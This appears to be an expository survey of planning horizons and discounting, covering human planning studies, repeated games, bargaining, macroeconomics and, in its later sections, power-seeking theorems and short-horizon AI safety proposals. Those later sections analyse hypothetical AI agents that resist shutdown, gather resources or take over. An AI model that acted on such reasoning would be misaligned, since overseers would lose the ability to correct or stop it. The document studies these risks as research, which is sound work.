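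The best model included this pruning, along with an attraction to boxes that had paid well before, and it predicted 91 percent of choices. The volunteers also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as gains, but this didn't account for the pruning. They pruned about as much when it cost them money as when it cost nothing, so pruning seems more like a reflex than a deliberate way to save effort. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (2022) also found pruning, but no difference between the two groups, although in the original study people with more symptoms of mild depression had pruned more.

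### Planning with another person

Estimating a person's planning depth is harder when another player affects the results. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018) studied a ten-round trust game in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. A trustee who plans ahead can return a generous share early to encourage larger investments later.

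One model of exchanges between investors and trustees gives each player a planning horizon of 0, 2 or 7 steps, a level of guilt about unequal outcomes, and a limit on how deeply they reason about the other player's thinking. It fixes the discount factor γ at 1, so players don't discount later rewards. In simulations, trustees with a horizon of 2 took advantage of investors too early and built less trust than those with a horizon of 7.

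Because γ is fixed, the model cannot represent impatience separately. A player who foresaw all ten rounds but cared little about the later ones would probably appear to have a short horizon. Hula and colleagues say that a short horizon may reflect "cognitive limitations or impulsive behaviour".

They also tested whether their method could recover the horizons of simulated players. Its largest error was to estimate a horizon of 2 for investors with a true horizon of 7 when they played against trustees with a horizon of 2. Planning further ahead gave these investors no advantage, so they behaved like short-sighted ones. Among almost 200 real pairs, investors had shorter estimated horizons with some groups of trustees, including people with borderline personality disorder, than with anonymous trustees in the main comparison group. The investors may have planned less when their partners were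 erratic, or planning may have made less difference to their choices.

### Inferring goals and limits together

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior. An observer has to assume how patient the agent is and how far ahead it looks, and a wrong assumption leads to a wrong conclusion about what the agent wants.

Suppose an agent takes the cash, and an observer assumes that it has γ = 0.99 and plans as far as the summit. The observer concludes that the summit's reward is worth at most 1/0.99⁴, or about 1.04, to the agent. If the agent actually has γ = 0.5, the reward could be as high as 16. If it has k = 2 and a leaf value of zero, its choice gives no information about the summit's reward. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but an assistant that relied on the observer's estimate would see little reason to help the agent reach the summit.

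An observer can also make the opposite error. An agent with k = 1 and good leaf values climbs the hill. An observer who assumes k = 1 but leaf values of zero can explain the climb only by supposing that the agent finds the lower ledges rewarding in themselves.

Jacob and colleagues estimate the agent's rewards and planning budget together instead of assuming a fixed depth. For any proposed set of rewards, their method calculates how likely each action would be at each possible budget, then averages these probabilities, weighting each budget by how often the agent seems to use it. It chooses the rewards and budget frequencies that best explain the observed actions. The calculation is efficient because a search to depth 20 also produces the results for every shallower depth.

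The test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The table shows how often each method predicted an agent's next move.

| Assumption about the agent | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always searches 0 steps ahead | 5% |
| Always searches 20 steps ahead | 16% |
| Knows the value of each action but chooses with random error | 20% |
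| Has an unknown planning budget | 44% |

The method with an unknown budget also recovered the agents' search depths almost perfectly. The random-error method, a common way to model imperfect choices, showed no significant difference between an agent that searched one step ahead and one that searched twenty.

These conditions were favorable because the agents planned exactly as the method assumed. With human chess players, the method predicted 44.2 percent of moves, compared with 43.6 percent for a model with a fixed budget. Its budget estimates were more informative than this small gain suggests, since they were higher for stronger players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide when a hint would help. In the maze, for example, it could point an agent with a small budget towards the star it prefers, but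 an impatient agent that already knew the way would gain nothing from the hint.

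## Patience and foresight in repeated games and economic models

When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, each has to weigh an immediate gain against how the other will respond later. Heavy discounting and limited lookahead can both destroy cooperation, but limited lookahead can also sustain it.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

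Suppose they play round after round, and one of them follows a fixed rule: cooperate until the first defection, then defect forever. The other player has full foresight and a discount factor of δ, the game theorists' letter for γ. Its two main options are worth

Always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Always defect: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67, so the player defects. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5.

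Now suppose the player doesn't discount at all but sees only the current round and k more. With k = 0 it compares 5 with 3 and defects. With k = 1 it has four possible plans:

| This round | Next round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Defect | Defect | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The player cooperates, intending to defect in the next round. When that round comes, it can see one round further, so the same four totals apply and it puts off the defection again. It never defects, just as the receding-horizon planner never took its prize. Here the delay helps, because the player gets 3 in every round.

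A longer lookahead only postpones the planned defection, which always falls in the last round the player can see. If the player also discounts future payoffs, a longer lookahead doesn't change how patient it must be to delay defection. Waiting one more round replaces a payoff of 5 + δ with 3 + 5δ, which is higher when δ is above 0.5. One step of lookahead is therefore enough for this player to act as it would with unlimited foresight.

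The player needs more lookahead if the opponent is slower to retaliate. Suppose the opponent starts defecting m rounds after the first defection. Delaying the defection by one round loses the player 2 now and gains it 4 after m rounds, so it cooperates only if k is at least m and δᵐ is above 0.5. With m = 10, it must look at least ten rounds ahead and have a δ above about 0.93.

This cooperation depends on a window that moves with the player. If the game has a known last round, the window eventually reaches it and stops moving, and the player defects in that round. Cooperation also depends on an opponent that responds only to past moves. An opponent that could foresee a defection in the last round would have no reason to cooperate in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn, so two fully foresighted players defect throughout, however many rounds there are.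 If the opponent always cooperated, the short-sighted planner would defect at once, because it would lose nothing by doing so.

Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, argues that the theory of infinitely repeated games can apply to a game that ends, as long as the players don't take the ending into account. Players can therefore be able to cooperate because they don't look ahead to the last round.

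### What patience makes possible

If both players follow the rule of cooperating until the first defection, and δ is at least 0.5, neither can gain by switching to another strategy. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, trace equilibria of this kind to work by James Friedman. With a payoff of T for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, the condition is

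δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Lowering T from 5 to 4, as in Rubinstein's version of the game, reduces the required δ from 1/2 to 1/3.

The folk theorems extend this result to other games and outcomes. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can force on it, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. For any combination of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs, some equilibrium comes as close to it as desired if δ is close enough to 1. The players follow an agreed sequence of moves, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player to its minmax payoff from then on.

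Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating, so constant defection is an equilibrium at every δ. The theorems also set no limit on how far the players can reason.

### Patience in bargaining

Patience also affects how players divide a gain. In a bargaining model that Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to split a prize of 1, and each rejection delays the agreement by one round. A proposer offers just enough to make the other player accept, which is the discounted value of what that player would get by rejecting the offer and proposing next. If the first proposer has discount factor δ₁ and the other player δ₂, the first proposer gets

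(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

Two players with δ = 0.9 split the prize about 53 to 47 in favor of the proposer. If the responder's δ falls to 0.5, the proposer gets 91 percent, because the responder loses more by waiting.

Limited lookahead has a less regular effect. Suppose a responder with δ = 0.9 sees only the next k rounds and treats everything after them as worth nothing to either player. With k = 0, it accepts any offer. With k = 1, it expects to make the final proposal and take the entire prize, so it rejects anything below 0.9. With k = 2, the other player appears to make the final proposal, so the responder accepts as little as 0.09. As k grows, the lowest acceptable offer alternates above and below 0.47, moving closer to it.

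The responder with k = 1 can also defeat its own plan. It rejects 0.47, hoping to get everything in the next round. When that round comes, it sees one round further, where the other player seems to make the final proposal. It therefore offers the other player 0.9 and keeps 0.1.

### When both players have limited foresight

Only one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma above planned with a moving window, but Rubinstein describes a game in which both do. The players take turns choosing whether to give, which earns the giver −2 and the other player 3, or refuse, which earns both 0. Both give until one refuses, after which neither gives again. Each player sees its current move and the two that follow.

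A player in this game plans to give now, receive 3 and then refuse, for a total of −2 + 3 + 0 = 1. Refusing now would bring 0, so it gives. At its next turn it makes the same plan and gives again, so it is always wrong about its own next move, even though it predicts the other player's moves correctly.

Philippe Jehiel proposed a different concept that rules out such mistakes. In Jehiel (1995), *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, two players take turns, and each has its own length of foresight. Before moving, a player forecasts the moves, its own included, that would follow each of its possible actions. It then picks the action with the highest average payoff over the period it can foresee. In a limited-forecast equilibrium, all forecasts are correct, even those for actions the player doesn't take. If each player has finitely many actions, an equilibrium always exists,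 and the players' moves repeat in a cycle.

In the giving game, a player with correct forecasts knows that it will give again at its next turn. Its total over the three moves it sees is −2 + 3 − 2 = −1, so it refuses to give and cooperation breaks down. The player would cooperate if it saw only two moves, for a total of 1, or if it saw four, for a total of 2.

A player with limited foresight can't deduce its own later moves, so it has to learn them. In *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998), each player considers many forecasting rules and acts on the one that has fitted past play best. Players also occasionally try other actions by mistake and see what follows. Otherwise, a wrong forecast about an untried action could last forever. As mistakes become rarer, the players almost certainly end up in a limited-forecast equilibrium.

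Lilico's *Limited Foresight* (2003), a doctoral thesis supervised by Jehiel, illustrates the concept with a single agent that sees one step ahead. The agent can take a payoff of 1 and stop, or take 0 and then choose between 2 and 0. Choosing the 2 leads to a loss of 3, which the agent can't see at first. An ordinary planner continues, hoping to get the 2, then notices the loss and settles for 0. An agent that has learned that it never takes the 2 stops at once with 1.

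However, knowing its own habits doesn't always help an agent. *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Jehiel, 2003) gives a similar example in which the ordinary planner also changes its plan but happens to reach a reward of 2, while the agent with correct forecasts stops with a reward of 1.

Rubinstein objects to both approaches because the ordinary planner knows the other player's plans but not its own, and Jehiel's player treats its later moves as fixed although it could change them. Lilico answers the second objection by proving that Jehiel's concept is equivalent to one in which players choose a full plan for as far ahead as they can see, but exclude any plan they have learned they won't keep.

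Lilico and Jehiel also used limited lookahead to explain why some people smoke when young and quit later. A change in how far ahead they look is enough to produce this pattern, without addiction, a change in tastes or new information about health. An economist who saw only the behavior might conclude that these people had become more patient.

### When shorter foresight is an advantage

Looking further ahead can leave a player worse off, even if all its forecasts are correct. Jehiel gives an example in which the players take turns, with player 1 choosing U or D and player 2 choosing L or R. Each action stays in force until that player's next turn. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

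| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| D | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |

Neither player discounts, and player 2 sees one period ahead. Suppose first that player 1 considers only its immediate payoff. It would answer R with U, because U gives it 2 instead of 1, and player 2 would then get only 2. Player 2 therefore sticks to L, player 1 plays D, and player 1 gets an average payoff of 3.

With full foresight, player 1 realizes that player 2 will return to L after playing R, whatever player 1 does. Answering R with D then earns player 1 1 + 3 = 4 over two rounds, while U earns 2 + 1 = 3, so player 1 stays with D. Player 2 exploits this by alternating between L and R, and player 1's average falls to 2. Foresight hurts player 1 here because its short-sighted switch to U had deterred player 2 from playing R.

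Player 1 forecasts perfectly but loses because its opponent adjusts, whereas in Nau's pathology deeper search makes a program's estimates less accurate. In a two-player zero-sum game, gaining perfect foresight can't harm a player whose opponent already has it.

Players with short foresight may survive competition with more farsighted ones. *Three steps ahead* studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length, where a player's foresight determines how many rounds before the end it learns when the game will stop. Each player has some chance of learning its opponent's foresight. If that chance is neither too low nor too high, a mix of players who look one step ahead and players who look three can be stable, and they cooperate early in the game.

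*Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) models players who see only a limited number of rounds ahead and make vague, randomly varying guesses about what lies beyond. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such players can cooperate in every round, but defection in every round can't be an equilibrium path. The folk theorems, by contrast, never rule out constant defection.

Jehiel (1998), in *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting*, suggests that patience can also have the opposite effect, and that cooperation may be easier to sustain when players are not too patient. A likely reason is that patient players give more weight to the part of the future they can only guess at, so random changes in those guesses can outweigh what they correctly foresee.

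### Finite planning horizons in macroeconomics

Standard macroeconomic models assume that households and firms plan over an endless future. In these models, a central bank's promise about interest rates many years away can have an implausibly strong effect today, a problem economists call the forward guidance puzzle. In *Monetary Policy Analysis When Planning Horizons Are Finite*, Woodford (2019) instead models people as looking ahead only a limited distance, an approach based on chess and Go programs.

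Na and Xie (2023), in *A Behavioral New Keynesian Model of a Small Open Economy under Limited Foresight*, apply the idea to exchange rates. Households in the model have an ordinary discount factor and a separate planning horizon. Within the horizon, they use everything they know, including announced changes in policy. Beyond it, they rely on a value function learned from experience, which plays the same role as a planner's leaf values. This function depends on a household's own circumstances, such as its savings, but not on the state of the wider economy.

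A household with a horizon of eight quarters ignores a new policy announced for the ninth. It starts to respond one quarter later, when the policy comes within its horizon. If the government repeats the policy often enough, the household gradually updates its value function from experience, so a familiar policy can affect behavior further in advance than a new one.

Discounting weakens the response to distant events gradually, with no cut-off. Suppose a household's response to a policy T quarters away is 0.9ᵀ times its response to an immediate one. The response is then 43 percent of full strength at eight quarters, 39 percent at nine and 12 percent at twenty.

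A population of households with different horizons can produce the same figures. Suppose that 90 percent of households can see at least one quarter ahead, 90 percent of those can see at least two, and so on. The share that can see at least T quarters ahead is then 0.9ᵀ. If each household responds fully to policies within its horizon and ignores the rest, the average response is also 0.9ᵀ, even though no household discounts.

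| Quarters until the policy | One household with a horizon of 8 | One household that discounts by 0.9 | Average over households with mixed horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| 8 | 100% | 43% | 43% |
| 9 | 0% | 39% | 39% |
| 20 | 0% | 12% | 12% |

Other mixtures of horizons produce other discount curves. If the share of households that can see at least T quarters ahead is 1/(1 + T), for example, the population seems to discount hyperbolically. Noisy forecasts can produce the same curve in a single agent.

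Total spending can't distinguish mixed horizons from discounting. If each household's response is proportional to the size of the policy, doubling the policy would double the average response in both cases. Data on individual households could distinguish them, because with mixed horizons some households respond fully and the others not at all, while with discounting every household responds a little. In a real economy, households also affect one another through prices and wages, which makes the comparison harder.

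Forecast errors also help distinguish impatience from limited foresight. An impatient household with full foresight cares less about the future but makes no systematic errors in predicting it. Na and Xie's households make such errors because their value functions adjust slowly to changes in the economy. In simulations, these errors reproduce a pattern found in currency markets, where bonds in higher-interest currencies earn predictable extra returns at first, before the pattern reverses.

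## When each kind of farsightedness leads an agent to keep its options open

A household that can't foresee its needs ten years from now can still prepare by saving, because money will help with most of them. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some actions help with a wide range of goals. This worries AI safety researchers because staying switched on and gathering resources are also useful for many goals, so an AI system might resist shutdown or take resources from people whatever its goal is. Whether an agent keeps its options open depends on both its patience and its foresight, which don't always have the same effect.

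### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues measure power, the ability to achieve goals in general, across a whole range of possible reward functions. Their measure, written POWER, takes the value of the best policy for each one and averages the results:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted return the agent can get from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The weights on all later rewards add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

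Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent with no choices has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can move directly to any of n states and stay there gets the best of n random rewards, which averages n/(n + 1). Its POWER is therefore 2/3 with two such states and 3/4 with three.

Turner and colleagues also describe an agent that receives a new task from time to time and has as much free time as it needs in between. It should spend that time moving to the state with the most POWER, where it will be best prepared for whatever task comes next.

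The discount factor affects which states have the most POWER. In a maze where the agent can stay put or move to a neighboring cell, an agent with γ close to zero cares only about its next position. Its POWER is 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a junction with three exits. A patient agent can reach every cell from anywhere, so its position affects its POWER much less. At γ = 0.99, the POWER of neighboring cells differs by at most about 0.01.

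A second measure, *optimality probability*, is the chance that an action is the best one under a randomly drawn reward function. It measures how often agents that already know their goals would take a particular action, whereas POWER measures how useful a state would be to an agent that might have any goal.

### Three endings later or two now

In an example from the early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues compare two states. An agent in the first state has to pass through one more state before it can choose among three final states, while an agent in the second can immediately choose between two. Once the agent reaches a final state, it stays there forever.

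With the same random rewards, the forced step brings 1/2 on average, and the best of three final states brings 3/4 at every step after that. The first state therefore has a POWER of

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

The second state has a POWER of 2/3 for every γ. The two states have equal POWER when γ = 2/3, and the first has more when γ is higher.

The same comparison can also be made for an agent with limited lookahead, though Turner and colleagues don't make it. If the agent doesn't discount and counts only the next k rewards, its best total averages 1/2 + 3(k − 1)/4 from the first state and 2k/3 from the second.

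| k | One forced step, then three endings | Two endings at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 2.67 |

The tie comes at k = 3, which is also the mean horizon at γ = 2/3. In both cases the forced step carries a third of the total weight, which exactly cancels the benefit of a third ending. If the agent had to pass through ten states first, it would need a γ above 0.96 or a k above 30 for the three endings to be worth more.

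### What holds for every discount factor

The final version of the paper includes Proposition 6.9, which holds for every γ. Suppose an agent can enter one of two separate branches, and the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states would match every course of action in the smaller branch with one in the larger. Turner and colleagues proved that entering the larger branch then tends to be optimal and tends to give the agent more POWER.

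The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the smaller branch better, exchanging the rewards of the matched states makes the larger branch better, because the larger branch then offers everything the smaller one did. Every reward function that favors the smaller branch therefore has a counterpart that favors the larger one. "Tends to" means that at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards to the states favor the larger branch as favor the smaller.

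The argument works for any γ because the matched rewards arrive at the same times. For the same reason, it works for a planner with any k and a leaf value of zero, although the extra options may be too far away to make a difference.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has two connected positions. The agent can stay in either position in the right room, but in only one in the left room. At every γ, going right therefore tends to be at least as good as going left, and going left tends to be at least as good as shutting down.

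The copy has to match in timing as well as in the number of options, so the proposition doesn't apply to the choice between two endings now and three after a forced step. Theorem 6.13 removes this restriction, but only for agents that maximize average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the loop of states it ends up in, however long it takes to get there, so it tends to head for parts of the world with more loops to choose from.

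A corollary is that these agents tend not to end up in any given state that they can never leave. Researchers often represent shutdown as such a state. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor avoiding the ghost and staying alive for now, because death is only one of many possible endings.

### How patience affects resistance to shutdown

The early version of the paper assumes that every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution. Under this assumption, there is no instrumental convergence at γ = 0, because the agent moves to the next state with the highest reward, and every available state is equally likely to have it, no matter which states can be reached from it. There is also no instrumental convergence in worlds where changing γ can never change the best policy.

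At the other extreme, Turner and colleagues consider a textbook world with eleven states, where the agent can stay in any state forever. As γ approaches 1, the agent does best by settling in the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so for any given state, avoiding it is optimal under 10/11 of reward functions.

Suppose this state is shutdown, and the agent will end up there unless it acts to prevent it. Turner and colleagues point out that prevention is still optimal for 10/11 of reward functions in the limit, however complicated prevention is. With less patience, the reward lost during prevention matters. If prevention takes five steps that bring no reward, and rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, prevention is optimal for a share γ⁵ × 10/11 of reward functions. For an undiscounted planner that counts the next k rewards, the share is (1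 − 5/k) × 10/11, or zero if k is 5 or less.

| Mean horizon or lookahead | Share that prevent shutdown: discounting, full foresight | Share that prevent shutdown: no discounting, limited lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps (γ = 0.5 or k = 2) | 3% | 0% |
| 10 steps (γ = 0.9 or k = 10) | 54% | 45% |
| 100 steps (γ = 0.99 or k = 100) | 86% | 86% |

Both kinds of short-sightedness reduce resistance to shutdown in this example. But the shallow planner accepts shutdown only because the benefits of avoiding it lie beyond its search. If it learned to estimate those benefits, it could resist without looking further ahead. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has also studied the connection between patience and shutdown.

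### When short foresight makes options more attractive

Limited lookahead can also make an agent keep its options open more often than an agent with full foresight would. Suppose a very patient agent can go left or right. Going left takes it through two states to a choice of three endings, and going right takes it through one state to a choice of two endings.

With full foresight, the agent heads for the best of the five endings, so it goes left 60 percent of the time. With k = 1 and a leaf value of zero, it compares only the first state on each path and goes left half the time. With k = 2, it sees the two endings on the right but only another intermediate state on the left. The nearer endings usually look better, so it goes left only 38 percent of the time.

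Now suppose the agent with k = 1 has a map showing how many endings each path has, but not their rewards. If it uses the average value of the best ending as its leaf value, which is 3/4 on the left and 2/3 on the right, it always goes left.

| Agent | How often it goes left | Average reward per step in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Full foresight | 60% | 0.83 |
| k = 1, leaf value of zero | 50% | 0.71 |
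| k = 1, values the number of endings | 100% | 0.75 |

The agent that counts endings does better than the other shallow planner, although it keeps its options open even when the best ending is on the right. This fits Turner's remark in the 2019 exchange that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent with limited lookahead. Such an agent may know exactly what it wants but not where to find it, so an average over possible rewards represents its own uncertainty.

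The heuristic still depends on the agent's patience. If γ were below 2/3, going right at the fork would be better on average, because three endings later would be worth less than two endings sooner.

### Empowerment and its fixed horizon

An older measure, *empowerment*, uses a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor. Christoph Salge and colleagues define n-step empowerment as the most information an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce after n steps. An agent that can produce any of eight observations has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

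In this respect n resembles lookahead depth, but empowerment depends only on the situation at step n, whereas a planner with k = n also counts the rewards along the way. With one forced step before three endings, empowerment is 0 bits at n = 1 and about 1.6 bits for every larger n. With two endings immediately available, it is always 1 bit. Empowerment therefore favors the three endings from n = 2 onward, while the total of the next k rewards favors them only from k = 4, because the forced step lowers that total.

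Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount factor. They describe a world where empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even. For example, an agent that can visit either of two rooms but must return to the hall after each visit has 1 bit of empowerment when n is odd and none when n is even. The value keeps switching however large n gets. The agent's POWER, by contrast, approaches a single value as γ approaches 1, about 0.58 with the random rewards used above.

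Empowerment can also fail to measure control over a whole sequence of events. In one world, an agent can choose both a state it passes through and the state where it ends up, while in another world, an agent can choose either but not both. The two agents have the same empowerment at every n, although the first can satisfy more goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a version of empowerment based on whole sequences might solve this problem.

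### Options an agent can't find

POWER is defined for an agent that finds the best policy for any goal, which can give strange results. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery numbers, but it would be odd to say that a person therefore has the power to win the lottery.

Turner and colleagues therefore define a version for bounded agents. For each reward function and γ, it uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best that exists. In their example, an agent goes left or right and then chooses from an enormous number of actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one ending and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third ending, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth.

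The right side has more endings, so it has more POWER. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the third or fourth ending. The agent gains more usable power by going left, because the left side offers it two usable endings and the right side only one.

The agent's power also increases as it learns. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its bounded POWER at the start is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 when it can reach the three easy endings, and 5/6 when it can reach all five. Its patience and the world stay the same, and every ending is two steps away. The hard part is finding the right action among so many, so an extra step of lookahead wouldn't help.

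Limited lookahead doesn't always reduce an agent's usable power either. If an agent with k = 1 has to pass through a state before choosing among three endings, it sees all three in time to pick the best. It loses power only when it has to commit to a path before it can see what that path offers, as at the fork.

### Agents that don't find the best policy

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theory to agents that don't choose optimally. The extension requires only that an agent's decisions be *retargetable*, meaning that changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another.

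Suppose Pac-Man can end the game by dying, by eating a cherry or by eating an apple, and these outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0. An agent that picks the highest reward will choose death. Swapping the rewards for death and the cherry makes the agent choose the cherry, and swapping the rewards for death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Every reward function that favors death therefore has two distinct variants that favor staying alive.

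If every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct variants that lead to the larger set, then by the general theorem at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that chooses death whatever its rewards, because that agent isn't retargetable.

Whether an agent tends to keep its options open also depends on whether it is retargetable over its immediate actions or over what eventually happens. Suppose an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with five basic actions, will die unless its first action is to climb down a ladder. An agent that considers only the immediate reward for each action will choose one of the other four under most reward functions, and die. An agent that plans for the final screen after 1,000 steps will usually choose the ladder, because it can reach far more screens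 if it survives. An agent can behave like the first one either because it is completely impatient or because it doesn't look beyond its first action.

For trained agents, retargetability depends on how much of the world they can learn to reach. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms had no effect on it. A method that explores three more rooms can discover a sword. If that method trains an agent that stays in the first room for a key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword will train one that leaves. Better exploration can therefore make an agent more inclined to keep its options open, even if γ stays the same.

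Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method has to be able to train agents for many tasks. They also warn that a trained agent may not pursue the reward function used to train it. So a retargetable method might produce agents with different goals for different rewards, but those goals might not exactly match the rewards.

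### More power can be a detour

Even an optimal and very patient agent doesn't always move toward the state with the most POWER. Trade school, for example, preserved options but was a detour for most of the students choosing between it and college. In an example with the same numbers, Turner and colleagues calculate that the state with three endings has a POWER of 3/4 and the state with two has 2/3. Yet moving to the first state is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions.

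The two measures give different results because the students in the example already know which career they want. A student who didn't know but expected to find out later would have a good reason to start with trade school if the possible extra year didn't matter much. Better foresight would make this student less inclined to keep options open.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows that some pairs of options can't be ranked by how much power they give an agent. If each option is better for some goals, knowing that agents generally want power may not help predict which one an agent will choose. The paper argues that this knowledge is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would have little need for the options it gave up.

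### What the theorems leave out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these theorems provide little support for the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. He objects that they assume very little about the people who design AI systems. Designers choose reward functions with some care, so we can't use the share of all possible reward functions that favor an action to predict how often designers will choose such a function. He also objects that the models give agents enough intelligence to overpower humanity but very simple motives and little moral understanding.

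Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that showing AI is an existential threat requires showing that agents are likely to seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity. A preference for keeping options open is much weaker than that. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

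Turner and colleagues conjecture the stronger conclusion that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others when γ is close to 1, but they don't prove it or claim to. They say their concern is that so many goals favor seeking power that developers need a specific reason to believe theirs doesn't, not that developers will choose goals at random.

A second objection is to how the theorems count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there, so developers could make a dangerous agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland.

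A defender could answer that a sensible agent wouldn't care about the differences between thousands of ways to count sheep. Thorstad agrees, but points out that this undermines the original argument about shutdown, which also relied on counting states. The defender would have to count only the outcomes that matter to the agent, which requires knowing something about its goals as well as which states are possible.

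Thorstad's third objection is that swapping rewards in a mathematical model is weak evidence of what a particular agent will do. A model can reverse the values of someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, but that doesn't mean they could easily have turned out that way. Turner and Tadepalli's work partly answers this objection, since changing the rewards used in training can change what an agent does. The work shows that a training method can produce agents with other goals, but not how likely this is to happen by accident. That depends on how reliably training gives agents the goals their developers intend, which the theorems don't address.

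### Enough time to use the power

Power is useful to an agent only if the agent cares about a period long enough to gain the power and use it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose argument about power-seeking AI Thorstad examines, says an AI system must meet this condition to have a reason to take over the world. A system that cares only about bringing someone coffee in the next five minutes has nothing to gain from a takeover that would take longer.

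How farsighted an agent must be to seek power depends on how quickly the power pays off. Suppose an agent could spend 100 steps gaining power, earning no reward during that time, and then earn twice as much per step as it otherwise would. If it discounts future reward by a factor of γ per step, it benefits only when γ¹⁰⁰ is above 1/2, which requires a γ above about 0.993. If it doesn't discount but cares only about the results of a task with a fixed end, it benefits only when the task lasts more than 200 steps. A year-long task might therefore give an agent a reason to seek power that pays off within months, but not power that pays off only after the year is over.

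Carlsmith's conditions also include foresight, since an agent has to consider a plan for gaining power before it can choose it. Better planning could make an agent seek power if it had overlooked a plan it would have chosen, but not if it would have rejected the plan anyway.

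## Safety proposals that give AI systems short horizons

Several safety proposals try to keep AI systems from making harmful long-term plans, such as plans to gain power. Some shorten the period over which the agent counts rewards, while others restrict systems that can plan far ahead. A few exclude certain kinds of consequences from the agent's calculations without setting a time limit.

### An agent in a sealed room

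*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses a button to leave early, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

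The agent maximizes its total undiscounted reward for the current episode, so every reward within the episode has a weight of 1 and every later reward has a weight of 0. Its planning can still extend past the end of the episode. It might work out exactly how to take over the world once the operator leaves, but it would gain nothing from the takeover, because it would already have received all the rewards it cares about.

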